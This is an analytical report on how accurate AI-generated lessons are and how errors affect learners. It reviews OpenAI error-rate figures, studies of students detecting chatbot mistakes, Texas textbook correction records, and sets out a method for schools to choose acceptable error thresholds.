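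OpenAI used three sets of difficult prompts. One resembles ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another comes from conversations in which users had flagged an error, and the last consists of medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a rate over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

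In its launch announcement, OpenAI compares models by the share of their responses to financial, medical and legal prompts that contain at least one error. This share was about 68% lower for Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% lower for Luna.

These are large improvements, but a teacher can't tell from a relative reduction how many errors remain. A 60% cut could mean that the error rate fell from 10% to 4%, or from 2% to 0.8%. OpenAI also warns that error rates on such difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use.

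In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again tested conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. Instead of the claim-level rate, it reported how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. Two OpenAI cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also test factual accuracy on user-flagged cases.

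A school could easily copy the measure of repeated errors by keeping a file of mistakes teachers have found and rerunning the prompts that produced them on each new version. However, a set of prompts chosen because an old model failed on them is biased against that model. If some of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, part of Astra's advantage may come from how OpenAI selected the prompts.

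For prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, there are absolute figures from 2025. The August rows below come from a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5, and the December rows are figures from the GPT-5.2 system card as reported by Aigazine, a news site:

| Model | Date of figures | Claims with an error | Responses with at least one major error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 12.9% | 20.6% |
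| GPT-5 Thinking | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears twice. Between August and December, its claim error rate fell by three quarters while its response error rate rose by half. If the model had simply become more accurate, both rates would probably have fallen, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error must have changed. Rates from different cards therefore can't show a trend, and only models tested together are comparable.

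The error rate could also depend heavily on whether only major errors count. In December 2025, OpenAI counted a response as faulty only if it contained a major error, but in August 2026 any factual error was enough. According to the August 2025 chart, GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response. With 12.9% of claims wrong, that implies about one wrong claim per response on average. Yet only about a fifth of responses had a major error, so most of the errors must have been minor or concentrated in a minority of responses.

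A claim error rate of 0.8% is also so low that the grader's false alarms alone could produce it.

Judging by these figures, newer models seem to make far fewer errors than GPT-4o did. But none of the figures covers lessons or timelines specifically, so a school would still need to measure the error rate in its own material.

### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to recalculate a published rate and see how uncertain it is. OpenAI reports a 95% interval beside each rate for some of the other tests in the Astra card. For example, the model resisted 91.5% of prompts designed to get help with cyberattacks, with an interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. A KnowledgeTrail result in the same style would be "52 of 61 relationship paragraphs contained no error (85%; 95% interval 70% to 94%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 within participants)."

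The checklist below covers what else to publish, with KnowledgeTrail as the example:

| What to report | What Suh and colleagues published |
| --- | --- |
| The exact model version, prompts, users and topics | The prompts, participants and topics, but only "GPT-4" for the model |
| What counts as one item, with any splitting instructions | One event, one year or one whole paragraph, with no splitting |
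| The number correct and the number checked, for each kind of claim | Both numbers |
| Claim-level and response-level rates, with the average number of claims per response | Only a response-level rate for paragraphs |
| Whether each rate is pooled or a session average | Session averages, labelled as such |
| The share of claims that are unverifiable or not judged, and how often the model declined to answer | Nothing |
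| The rule for dating events that never happened | No rule, and at least two such events got credit for their year |
| The reference sources, the checkers and how often they agreed | Very little |
| A 95% interval, the method and the allowance for clustering | No intervals |
| Counts for each session or topic | Only totals |
| The number of errors at each level of severity | No severity levels |
| A list of the errors, with the evidence for each | Three examples, out of 26 items marked wrong |

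## What errors do to learners

A teacher can use an accuracy rate of 98% to estimate how many false statements to expect, but the harm they do depends on whether students notice them and, if they don't, on what they remember afterwards. Researchers have tested this by giving some learners material with known errors and comparing those learners with others who saw no errors or were better prepared for them.

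### Errors with a textbook at hand

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help at any time. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. A button under every answer let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

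Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. When the chatbot made errors, learners' average accuracy on the practice problems was 25% to 30%, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group that saw no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. Even if everyone who reported an error then solved the problem, at least another 10% must have solved it without reporting anything. But most people who reported nothing got the problem wrong.

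The study was quasi-experimental: the researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences could hardly explain a gap of at least 30 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that people solved the problems in the same session in which they used the chatbot, so the scores don't show what they would still believe a month later. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' belief in their own ability.

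In interviews and surveys, some participants said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know too little to see a conflict. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. People who trusted it less correctly reported errors more often.

Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered accuracy more among women and among people who knew less about the subject beforehand. Stevens News gives no reason for the difference between women and men.

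In the Munich statistics exam, GPT-4's feedback contained errors far more often when the student's answer was wrong. The students who most need correct feedback may therefore get the most errors and, given the result for prior knowledge, be the least able to spot them. Li suggests that teachers could keep chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics.

### Gains from wrong feedback

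A randomised trial presented at the same conference seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues divided 252 learners into four groups. Three groups got feedback written by a language model on twelve mathematics problems, with errors in none, half or all of the cases. The fourth got no feedback. Learners answered the same test questions before and after, and the researchers measured how much their scores rose.

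Learners' scores rose significantly whether their feedback was fully correct or always contained an error, and both groups gained more than learners who received no feedback. Those whose feedback always contained an error also spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion than those without feedback.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Li and colleagues | Steinbach and colleagues |
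| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the errors appeared | Answers to questions that learners chose to ask | Feedback on set problems |
| What the researchers measured | Accuracy on practice problems | Gain between two tests |
| What they compared errors with | A chatbot without errors | No feedback at all |
| How they formed the groups | Quasi-experimentally | At random |

How much harm errors appear to do probably depends most on the comparison group. Material with errors can be worse than correct material and still be better than nothing, for example when an explanation gets the arithmetic wrong but teaches the right method. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in a single experiment in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Learners gained most from correct model-written explanations, less from explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, and least from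 seeing only the correct answer.

Learners can also notice errors when feedback is always wrong. In Steinbach's trial, learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising bad feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that people in the always-wrong group spotted the mistakes and thought harder about the problems as a result. Teachers sometimes use this effect by giving students a faulty solution to correct.

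The group with errors in half of its feedback is a better guide to ordinary use, because its members had to decide each time whether to believe what they read. Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for this group. This result doesn't support the idea that errors in general help learning, though with roughly 60 learners in each group, it doesn't prove that this group learned nothing.

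The trial's abstract is inconsistent about whether learners found wrong feedback useful. One sentence says they rated the always-wrong feedback as more useful than the other two kinds, but a later one says they rated feedback as less useful as errors increased. The first sentence is probably a slip, since the researchers base one of their conclusions on the second, but neither version is safe to rely on.

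The harm also depends on the kind of error. Herklotz and colleagues expect errors that students can easily see, such as a stray word in the wrong language, to cause mainly frustration, and well-written but wrong explanations to do more lasting damage. They did not test this on students. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research that found feedback particularly harmful when it tells a student that a wrong answer is correct. The student then has little reason to check the answer again.

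Most false claims in a history lesson are closer to the convincing kind. A learner can check a calculation by redoing it, but can't tell from the sentence "Sony launched PlayStation VR in 2020" that the year is wrong. Errors are also much rarer in current teaching systems, such as LearnLM, than in Steinbach's trial. Someone who has just read a hundred correct statements will probably not examine the next one closely.

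### Students who know they are judging

Students can do much better when finding errors is their only task. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems and asked whether each was correct. Two solutions were wrong. One was rejected by 36 students and the other by 34, a detection rate of 92%, compared with the 15% reporting rate in Li's study.

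These students had already studied the subject and knew that they were looking for mistakes. Half of the solutions they saw were wrong. They also rejected the two correct solutions 21% of the time. At the same rates, if only 20 of 1,000 solutions were wrong, they would reject about 18 of the wrong ones and more than 200 of the correct ones. Asking students to find errors in mostly accurate material could therefore teach them to doubt many true statements.

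Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more often were less accurate at judging whether the solutions were correct. This is weak evidence that heavy users believe more errors, because 16 of the 22 mistaken judgements were rejections of correct solutions, and the correlation is based on only four questions per student.

Asking the model again would not have helped much. Deutsch and Oca gave GPT-5.1 each problem a hundred times, and for both of the wrong solutions it chose the same wrong answer in most trials. A student who takes a repeated answer as confirmation would usually have become more confident in the error.

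### False history beside an accurate text

The closest experiments on history used films. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning* (Butler, Zaromb and colleagues, 2009), students read accurate texts and watched clips from popular films on the same topics. Each clip lasted five minutes and contained one fact that matched the text and one that contradicted it, according to Jarrett (2009) in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*. The two experiments involved 108 students and nine films (Live Science, *Students Recall More Hollywood than History*).

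One clip came from *Tombstone*, in which Doc Holliday shoots Johnny Ringo. Everding (2009) explains in *Historical movies help students learn* that Holliday was in a Colorado courtroom the day Ringo died, and that the official verdict was suicide. Under the codebook, the film's version would be a description error about how Ringo died and who was responsible.

A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. When the film agreed with the text, they recalled about 50% more facts correctly than when they had only read the text. When it disagreed, they often gave the film's version, up to half the time in some cases. They were often confident in these answers, and some remembered reading the false information in the text.

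So reading the correct version first did not protect the students, much as the textbook didn't protect most of Li's learners. The false memory about the source is also a problem for schools, because a pupil who reads a textbook and a model-written handout on the same topic may later insist that an error in the handout was in the book.

Each clip had one true and one false fact, but in a lesson with 98% accurate claims, repetition would help students remember far more facts than contradiction would hurt. Both effects may differ in written lessons, because a dramatic scene is probably easier to remember than a paragraph. They may also differ for younger pupils, who may know less history than the university students in the study.

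### Warnings that name the error

Butler and colleagues also tested whether a warning helped. Before each clip, some students got a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, some got a specific warning about the error in that clip, and others got none. The general warning made little or no difference. The specific warning "substantially reduced" the effect of the film's error, according to the study's abstract. Butler puts it more strongly in Everding's account, describing the effect as "completely negated".

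Telling students to look for errors themselves did not work either. In a follow-up study, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) told some students to watch for inaccuracies, as history teachers sometimes do to teach critical thinking. These students took in as much misinformation as the others. Some spotted an error and still repeated it in the later test. Feedback on what the errors were substantially reduced how often students repeated them.

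Helping students notice more errors may therefore not be enough. A student who correctly marks "1518" as wrong in a handout about Magellan may still write 1518 in an exam if nobody tells them the correct year is 1519.

A teacher who discovers an error after a lesson can still correct it. Higham et al. (2017) warned people after they had seen misinformation. A warning that identified the affected test questions eliminated the effect of the misinformation, but a general warning that some of the information had been false did not. A correction notice should therefore name the subject of the false claim and give the right answer, since a notice such as "Some dates in last week's handout were wrong" would probably achieve little.

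The standard notice on chatbots is a general warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a similar message on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised algebra with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. About a third were warned that Maddox could make mistakes and told to think critically about the guidance. The rest were only asked to read the messages carefully.

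Oddly, students who saw the warning about Maddox asked it for more hints, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for students who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time spent. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that students may have wanted further hints to clarify doubtful ones, or may have become less sure of their own work.

The experiment shows that a short warning can change what students do, but asking the same system for more help is not the same as checking whether its hints are correct. Because all the hints were correct, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped students catch mistakes. It also didn't measure learning, since cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

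### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried changing the chatbot's answers instead, including a version that wrote shorter ones. With shorter answers, learners got better at detecting faulty logic, presumably because a gap in an argument is easier to see when there is less text around it. They did not consult other sources more often, which they would need to do to catch a false date.

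Another version of the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its incorrect answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners need something to keep them engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that hedging every answer doesn't show learners which ones are wrong. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and hedges everything, a hedged answer is still right 95% of the time, so learners who ignore hedged answers lose the correct ones too. Hedging only particular claims should be more useful if the hedges are accurate. A reviewer's verdicts could show which claims to hedge. For example, a lesson could note that historians dispute the Peace of Callias and state the date of the Colosseum's opening without a hedge.

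### False causes and false dates

A false causal story may be harder to correct than a false date, partly because the correction may not supply a replacement, though no experiment seems to have compared the two directly. A student who learns that PlayStation VR came out in 2016 can substitute that for 2020, but one who learns that the discovery of vitamin D did not lead to the discovery of ergosterol loses an explanation and may have nothing to put in its place.

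The closest evidence concerns the continued influence effect, which is people's tendency to keep relying on information after it has been retracted. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* describes experiments in which a warning that explained the effect in detail reduced this reliance more than a general reminder that people don't always check facts before spreading them. Adding a plausible alternative explanation to the detailed warning reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it.

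Teachers should therefore replace a false cause with a true one where they can. If a lesson says that Magellan's expedition led to the Treaty of Tordesillas, the teacher should explain that Spain and Portugal signed it after Columbus's first voyage, to divide their claims to newly reached lands, rather than just cross out the sentence.

None of this proves that wrong dates are easier to correct than false causes, and some false causes may be easier. A student who knows that the treaty dates from 1494 can work out that an expedition that returned in 1522 did not cause it, but has nothing to reason from when given only a year.

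Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could put a false date and a false cause in the same lesson, tell some students that both are wrong, and give only half of those students the true cause. A week later, they could ask the students for the facts and for an explanation of the events. The explanation matters because a student who can repeat the correction may still use the false cause in an essay.

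### Links that nobody opens

A lesson can also show readers where its claims come from. Suh and colleagues tested KnowledgeTrail's source links in a separate study with six people. Each participant spent about 90 minutes exploring two topics with links beside key claims.

On seven-point scales, the participants gave the links an average of 6.3 for usefulness and 5.0 for their influence on trust. They trusted the text more even when they did not follow the links, which they described as a sign that the system wasn't "making things up". They rated the sources lower for quality (4.7) than for relevance (5.7). A broken link or an unfamiliar website was enough to lower their confidence. People with academic backgrounds questioned Wikipedia, while others accepted it.

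Suh and colleagues studied six people without a comparison group, so their study can't show how large the effect is. They also don't report how often the linked pages supported the text. But if an unopened link makes a claim more believable, it will do so whether the claim is true or false. Adding links could then make errors more harmful unless someone has checked that each source supports the sentence beside it.

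Participants were more likely to open a source when a claim surprised them or when the tool connected events that had no obvious relationship. Checking those connections is sensible, since relationship paragraphs were the least accurate part of KnowledgeTrail's output. Relying on surprise has the same weakness as the strategy that didn't work for Li's beginners, because a claim can only surprise people who already expected something else. Few students expect a particular launch date for a Sony headset, so most would not open the link beside "2020".

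## Judging whether material is suitable for students

An accuracy rate describes a whole body of text, but each student reads only part of it. A teacher can estimate how many errors a student will meet by multiplying the error rate by the number of items the student reads.

Suh and colleagues reported that 87% of KnowledgeTrail's relationship paragraphs were accurate. At that rate, if a student reads 20 such paragraphs over a term, an average of 2.6 (20 × 0.13) will contain an error. The chance that all 20 are accurate is 0.87^20, or about 6%, so the student has about a 94% chance of reading at least one inaccurate paragraph.

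The average of 2.6 faulty paragraphs per student holds however the errors are spread, but the 94% chance of meeting at least one assumes that errors are independent. If errors in one student's paragraphs have a correlation of 0.2, that chance falls to about 64% under the beta-binomial model, a standard model for clustered errors. More than a third of students would then meet no faulty paragraphs, and the rest would meet about four each. A teacher who looked over one student's screen could easily pick a student who met none and decide that the tool was reliable.

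The 87% is also uncertain, with an interval of 70% to 94%. The average number of faulty paragraphs would be 6 at 70% and 1.2 at 94%.

If 30 pupils each generate their own 20 paragraphs, about 78 of the 600 will be faulty, and no teacher has time to read them all. If every pupil gets the same 20 paragraphs, the teacher can check them all and correct any mistakes for the whole class.

### Severity, age, prior knowledge and review

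The 2.6 counts every faulty paragraph equally, and it assumes that nobody corrects any of them first. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions:

| Situation | Faulty paragraphs per student, on average | Chance of meeting at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 87% accuracy, independent errors | 2.6 | 94% |
| A teacher finds and corrects 60% of them first | 1.0 | 66% |
| Only serious errors count, and a quarter of faulty paragraphs have one | 0.65 | 48% |
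| Both of these | 0.26 | 23% |

The one-quarter figure is a guess, because Suh and colleagues don't publish severity levels. The 60% figure is similar to the share of planted errors that experts caught in Huang's study. A teacher working outside their own subject might catch far fewer.

How serious a factual error is depends on the purpose of the lesson. If a text dates the Colosseum's opening to 81 instead of 80, the error hardly matters in a lesson on why emperors paid for public buildings. It matters a good deal if students have to work out which emperor opened it, because Titus died in 81 and his brother Domitian succeeded him, so they could name Domitian instead of Titus.

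The evidence on students' prior knowledge is better than the evidence on their age. In Li's study, errors did more harm to learners who knew less about the subject, and learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The same handout might therefore suit a class revising a topic but not one meeting it for the first time. Younger pupils usually know less and are less able to look things up, so a stricter standard for them makes sense. But most of the experiments on errors involved adults or university students, and none compared age groups.

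### Correct but unsuitable

A text can pass every factual check and still be a poor lesson. Texas law treats accuracy and suitability as separate questions. The statute requires the state's board of education to find material "free from factual error and suitable for the subject and grade level" before approving it (Texas State Board of Education, *State Board of Education Instructional Materials Review and Approval*, 2023).

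The detailed rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026) define factual error more broadly than the codebook does. Their definition includes "any error that would interfere with student learning", such as a serious punctuation mistake, so reviewers who followed it would count more errors in the same text.

The rules address omissions by requiring coverage. Material for a full core subject must cover all of the state's curriculum standards, and each thing students should learn counts separately. This is similar to the codebook's list of required points, but on a much larger scale. A lesson on the Colosseum could make no false claims and still omit that spoils from the Jewish War helped pay for it.

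Balance is harder to write rules for. Checking more dates would not settle the dispute over Bluebonnet Learning, a reading and maths curriculum that the Texas Education Agency developed and the Texas board approved in 2024. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that several analyses found it heavily favours Christianity over other religions, and that historians and parents have objected that it plays down racism and slavery. The agency replies that religious references are only a fraction of the material.

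Texas has different people judge quality and suitability. Quality reviewers need teaching experience or strong knowledge of the subject. A suitability panel has three Texas residents and must reflect the political affiliations of the board's members. Schools may not want to copy this arrangement, but it allows for the fact that suitability is partly a question of values, which fact-checkers have no special authority to decide.

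Making a text easier to read can make it inaccurate. "The last emperor in the western half of the Roman Empire lost his throne in 476" is hard for an eight-year-old to read. "Rome's empire ended in 476" is easier but false, because the eastern half lasted until 1453. Simplified text therefore needs its own accuracy check, even if someone has already checked the original.

Material can be in the wrong order even when every page is accurate. Edison (2026) reports in *Errors in Texas-developed learning materials will cost millions* that one teacher complained that Bluebonnet's handwriting slides were in a different order from the workbook. An administrator found that a story listed in the teacher's guide was missing. A language model can make the same kind of mistake by using the word "consul" three paragraphs before explaining it.

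### How teachers' own chatbots fail

Teaching method is easiest to judge when the teacher has written down what should happen. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, studied chatbots that higher-education teachers had set up by writing instructions in ordinary language. They took 900 conversations between 35 of these chatbots and the people they were meant for, mostly students. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared each conversation with the teacher's instructions and looked for 29 kinds of failure. These are some of them:

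| Failure | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Skipped a step that the teacher required | 53.8% |
| Overloaded the user with information or questions | 37.1% |
| Didn't explain its role and what to expect | 33.4% |
| Broke a limit that the teacher had set | 16.6% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Gave the answer too early | 8.6% |

Skipped steps were more than five times as common as incorrect content. For example, a chatbot might explain the causes of a war correctly but skip the teacher's instruction to ask for the student's own ideas first.

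The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. The judge agreed well with human labels on 45 test conversations (a kappa of 0.85), but at a rate of 10%, only four or five of those would have contained incorrect content, too few to show how well the judge finds factual errors. Five popular chatbots also supplied 56% of the conversations, so one chatbot with unusually bad output could greatly affect the totals.

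Liu, Xiao and colleagues then added instructions to prevent the six most common failures, and tested the instructions on ten of the chatbots with 200 college students. Half the students used the original chatbots and half used the modified ones. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% of conversations to 2.1%, and information overload fell from 39.7% to 7.6%. Skipped steps fell only from 43.9% to 32.2%.

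The rate of giving the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. With 100 conversations in each group, this could be chance, but the researchers suspect that instructions to help less and ask fewer questions make a chatbot more likely to give the answer away. A school that tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed the possible increase in early answers.

### Errors in textbooks and encyclopedias

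Students already learn from material that contains mistakes, so it may be fairest to compare model-written text with the material it would replace. But published error counts for textbooks are hard to interpret.

Bluebonnet is the most recent example. Early in 2026, the Texas Education Agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 corrections to it, across more than 2,100 components. Four other publishers had together asked for 16. Of the Bluebonnet corrections, 547 replaced images with licensing problems, and others fixed typos, formatting and page numbers. The agency's spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the figure counted changes, some of which were simply improvements suggested by teachers.

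The same spokesperson gave the Associated Press a much lower total, about 1,900 changes, according to WTOP's *Hundreds of corrections being issued for Texas' Bible-infused curriculum*. That total apparently still includes duplicates, such as one correction made in both the workbook and the teacher's guide, so it isn't clear why the two totals differ. Another official called the factual errors "minimal" but gave no number.

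The public doesn't know how many false claims Bluebonnet contained or how many claims it made in total, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Small errors in print are expensive to correct. The agency expects to spend up to $8.4 million replacing and disposing of books, or a little under $5 per student in the affected schools. It has also fired the vendor it holds responsible.

Viadero (1991) reported in *Texas Board Delays Decision on Error-Filled History Texts* that citizens had shown the Texas board of education more than 230 factual errors in new US history textbooks that year. More than half were wrong dates. Others were much worse, such as one book's claim that American troops, rather than Cuban exiles, led the Bay of Pigs invasion.

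A teacher's edition suggested that the United States had settled the Korean War with the atomic bomb. The publisher explained that the sentence should have read "could have". Under the codebook, this is a plain factual error, although it came from two missing words rather than ignorance of the war.

An official committee had already reviewed these books and recommended them. A professor of history and economics, hired by two conservative campaigners to read the same books, found the 230 errors. By the following January, the count had passed 3,700, and many of the errors were factual (Viadero, 1992, *Texas Assesses $860,000 in New Fines For Textbook Errors*). One error found later was a statement that the Emancipation Proclamation took effect in 1963, a century late (Education Week, 1992).

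The larger figure also includes errors that weren't factual, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the increase must have come from people looking harder, so an error count depends on how thoroughly a book is checked as well as on how many errors it contains.

In 2002, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, had 16 reviewers examine 26 social studies textbooks. They listed 533 factual errors, or about 20 per book, and close to 70% led to changes. If a 500-page book makes 20 checkable claims per page, 20 errors would be 0.2% of its claims. The number of claims is a guess and the reviewers will have missed some errors, but the textbooks' error rate is probably well below the rate of invented events on KnowledgeTrail's timelines, which was 2%. It may not be below the error rate of current models.

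For encyclopedias, the best-known comparison dates from 2005. Nature, the science journal, sent experts pairs of articles on the same scientific subject, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. It got 42 usable reviews:

| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Factual errors, omissions or misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
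| The same, per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Britannica attacked the comparison and asked for a retraction. In its reply, Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and stood by the result.

These numbers illustrate how much the counting method matters. If Britannica's 123 faults were scattered at random over the 42 articles, only about 5% of the articles would have had none. Suh and colleagues apparently failed a relationship paragraph if it contained a single fault, and by that rule Britannica would have scored about 5%. This would not mean that GPT-4 was 17 times as accurate as Britannica, because the articles are longer than KnowledgeTrail's paragraphs and the 123 faults include omissions, which Suh and colleagues do not report checking for.

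### Three tools that researchers have tried with schools or students

Tests of newer educational tools have produced encouraging results, but each tool has a different design, and each test measured something different.

Google's LearnLM drafted maths messages that human tutors could edit or replace before a student saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that the tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. This count is probably too low, because the tutors flagged errors while reviewing the 926 drafts they had changed during the trial. No similar review covered the 2,691 drafts they had approved unchanged, so the count leaves out any errors they missed when approving those drafts.

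The five errors also have little in common with errors in a history lesson. One was mathematical and one was a few stray Chinese characters. In the other three, the model got a detail of the conversation wrong, such as which answer the student had chosen. The model's instructions also helped it a great deal by including the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The LearnLM team says the trial offers limited evidence for subjects such as history, where students have to interpret and argue.

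Learn Your Way, another Google system, rewrites a textbook chapter for a student's reading level and interests, then turns it into slides, audio lessons, quizzes and timelines. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook*, Martín, Globerson and colleagues (2025) had education experts rate the results for ten chapters, including ones on the Roman economy and the start of the Cold War. Three experts rated each component. Elidan and Haramaty (2025) report in *Learn Your Way* that the average rating was 0.85 or higher on every criterion, including accuracy.

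The experts gave a component 1 point if they agreed that it was "faithful to the source and accurate", half a point if it had minor inaccuracies or missing concepts, and nothing if it had major ones. An average of 0.85 could therefore mean that 70% of ratings were perfect and 30% were for minor problems, or that 85% were perfect and 15% were for major ones, so it is not the same as "85% accurate". The experts also judged accuracy largely by faithfulness to the chapter, so they might not have marked down a component that repeated a mistake from it.

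In a separate trial, 60 students aged 15 to 18 studied one chapter on the adolescent brain, half with Learn Your Way and half with an ordinary PDF reader. On a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group averaged 78% and the PDF group 67%. Everyone in the Learn Your Way group used its built-in quizzes, which the PDF reader didn't have, so the quizzes may explain much of the difference. The trial didn't test whether students picked up errors.

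The largest of the three trials tested Aila, the lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, whose automated lesson scoring had agreed only weakly with teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that, across 86 primary schools in England, teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for teachers without it. The resources from teachers with Aila were no worse. When it announced the trial, the foundation promised an independent panel that would not know which teachers had used Aila.

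The "no worse" result is reassuring about Aila as teachers really use it, but it is weak evidence about the text Aila writes, because teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week and many adapted what it produced. Teachers in both groups could also use other AI tools.

The foundation says that teachers still need to check AI-generated material for accuracy and sequence, which could take up most of the roughly 49 minutes a week they saved. Niwa's annotators each took about three minutes per claim. At that speed, a teacher could check 16 claims in 49 minutes, or roughly one paragraph like the invented one about Magellan. Newer teachers and those less sure of their subject benefited most, but they are probably also the least likely to notice an error.

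### Why none of these figures belongs beside 87%

It is tempting to rank the tools by their headline results, but the results have almost nothing in common:

| Tool | One item | How an item passes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowledgeTrail | A paragraph relating historical events | The checker finds no error | 52 of 61, or 87.0% as a session average |
| LearnLM | A drafted maths message | No tutor flags a factual error | 3,612 of 3,617 |
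| Learn Your Way | A component such as a set of slides | There is no pass mark, only an average rating | 0.85 or higher |
| Aila | A resource from a teacher who had access to Aila | There is no pass mark, only a comparison with other teachers' resources | No worse |
| EduWild | A whole conversation | An LLM judge finds no incorrect content | 89.9% |

The figures for KnowledgeTrail and EduWild are the closest, at 87.0% and 89.9%, but they come from different tasks. A KnowledgeTrail paragraph had to connect as many as eight historical events. A typical EduWild conversation had seven messages, including some from the student, and could be about anything from essay writing to library searches. The models were also about three years apart, since most of the EduWild chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers exported their settings.

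To compare tools fairly, a school would have to give each one the same topics, split all the output into claims by the same rules, and have the same people check those claims against the same sources. The school should check the text before any teacher edits it, and again afterwards if it wants to know how much the editing helps.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

Texas law requires publishers to guarantee that their material is free from factual error. This makes sense as a legal duty because it gives the state grounds to demand a correction, but it doesn't work as a test because no sample can prove that a text has no errors. The board approved Bluebonnet under this standard.

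A school needs a threshold that it can measure, and the threshold should depend on how students will use the material. One way to set it is as follows:

1. Describe the use: who will read the material, how much of it, and who will check it first.
2. Decide which errors are serious for that use, and how many of them a student may meet. This is a value judgement, so teachers should make it before they see any results.
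3. Calculate the highest acceptable error rate from the formula below.
4. Check a sample, and compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate, not with the measured rate itself.
5. Judge coverage, balance, level, sequence and teaching method separately. A good result on accuracy shouldn't make up for a bad one here.
6. Correct the errors, check the corrections, and repeat the measurement whenever the model or its instructions change.

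The formula for the third step is:

highest acceptable error rate = serious errors a student may meet / (items read × share of errors that review misses)

Here are three worked examples, each for a student who reads 20 paragraphs:

| Use | Share of errors that review misses | Serious errors allowed per student | Highest acceptable rate | Paragraphs to check, if none has a serious error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
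| A handout that a history teacher checks first | 40% | 0.2 | 2.5% | 120 |
| Background reading straight from an app | 100% | 0.2 | 1% | 300 |
| Exam revision notes straight from an app | 100% | 0.05 | 0.25% | 1,200 |

An allowance of 0.2 means that about one student in five or six encounters a serious error. Other schools may reasonably choose different numbers. The last column uses the 3/n rule of thumb. If the sample contains a serious error, or if errors cluster, the reviewer needs to check more paragraphs.

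Some uses of generated material don't require knowing its error rate. An answer key is short and one mistake affects the whole class, so someone should check every line. For an exercise in which students look for errors, the number of errors hardly matters as long as the teacher knows where they all are. A draft that a teacher will largely rewrite only has to be accurate enough that fixing it takes less time than starting from scratch.

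Suitability also depends on what the student would use instead. A student would lose something by switching from a good textbook to a less accurate text, but one with no other help might still gain from it, as Kumar's learners did from explanations with wrong arithmetic.

The last step, verifying corrections, is easy to neglect. The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) requires the agency to verify each correction. In June 2026, the Texas State Board of Education considered action against publishers that had failed to make required corrections or had introduced new errors while making them, according to its *Report on IMRA Cycle 2025 Confirmation of Changes* (2026).

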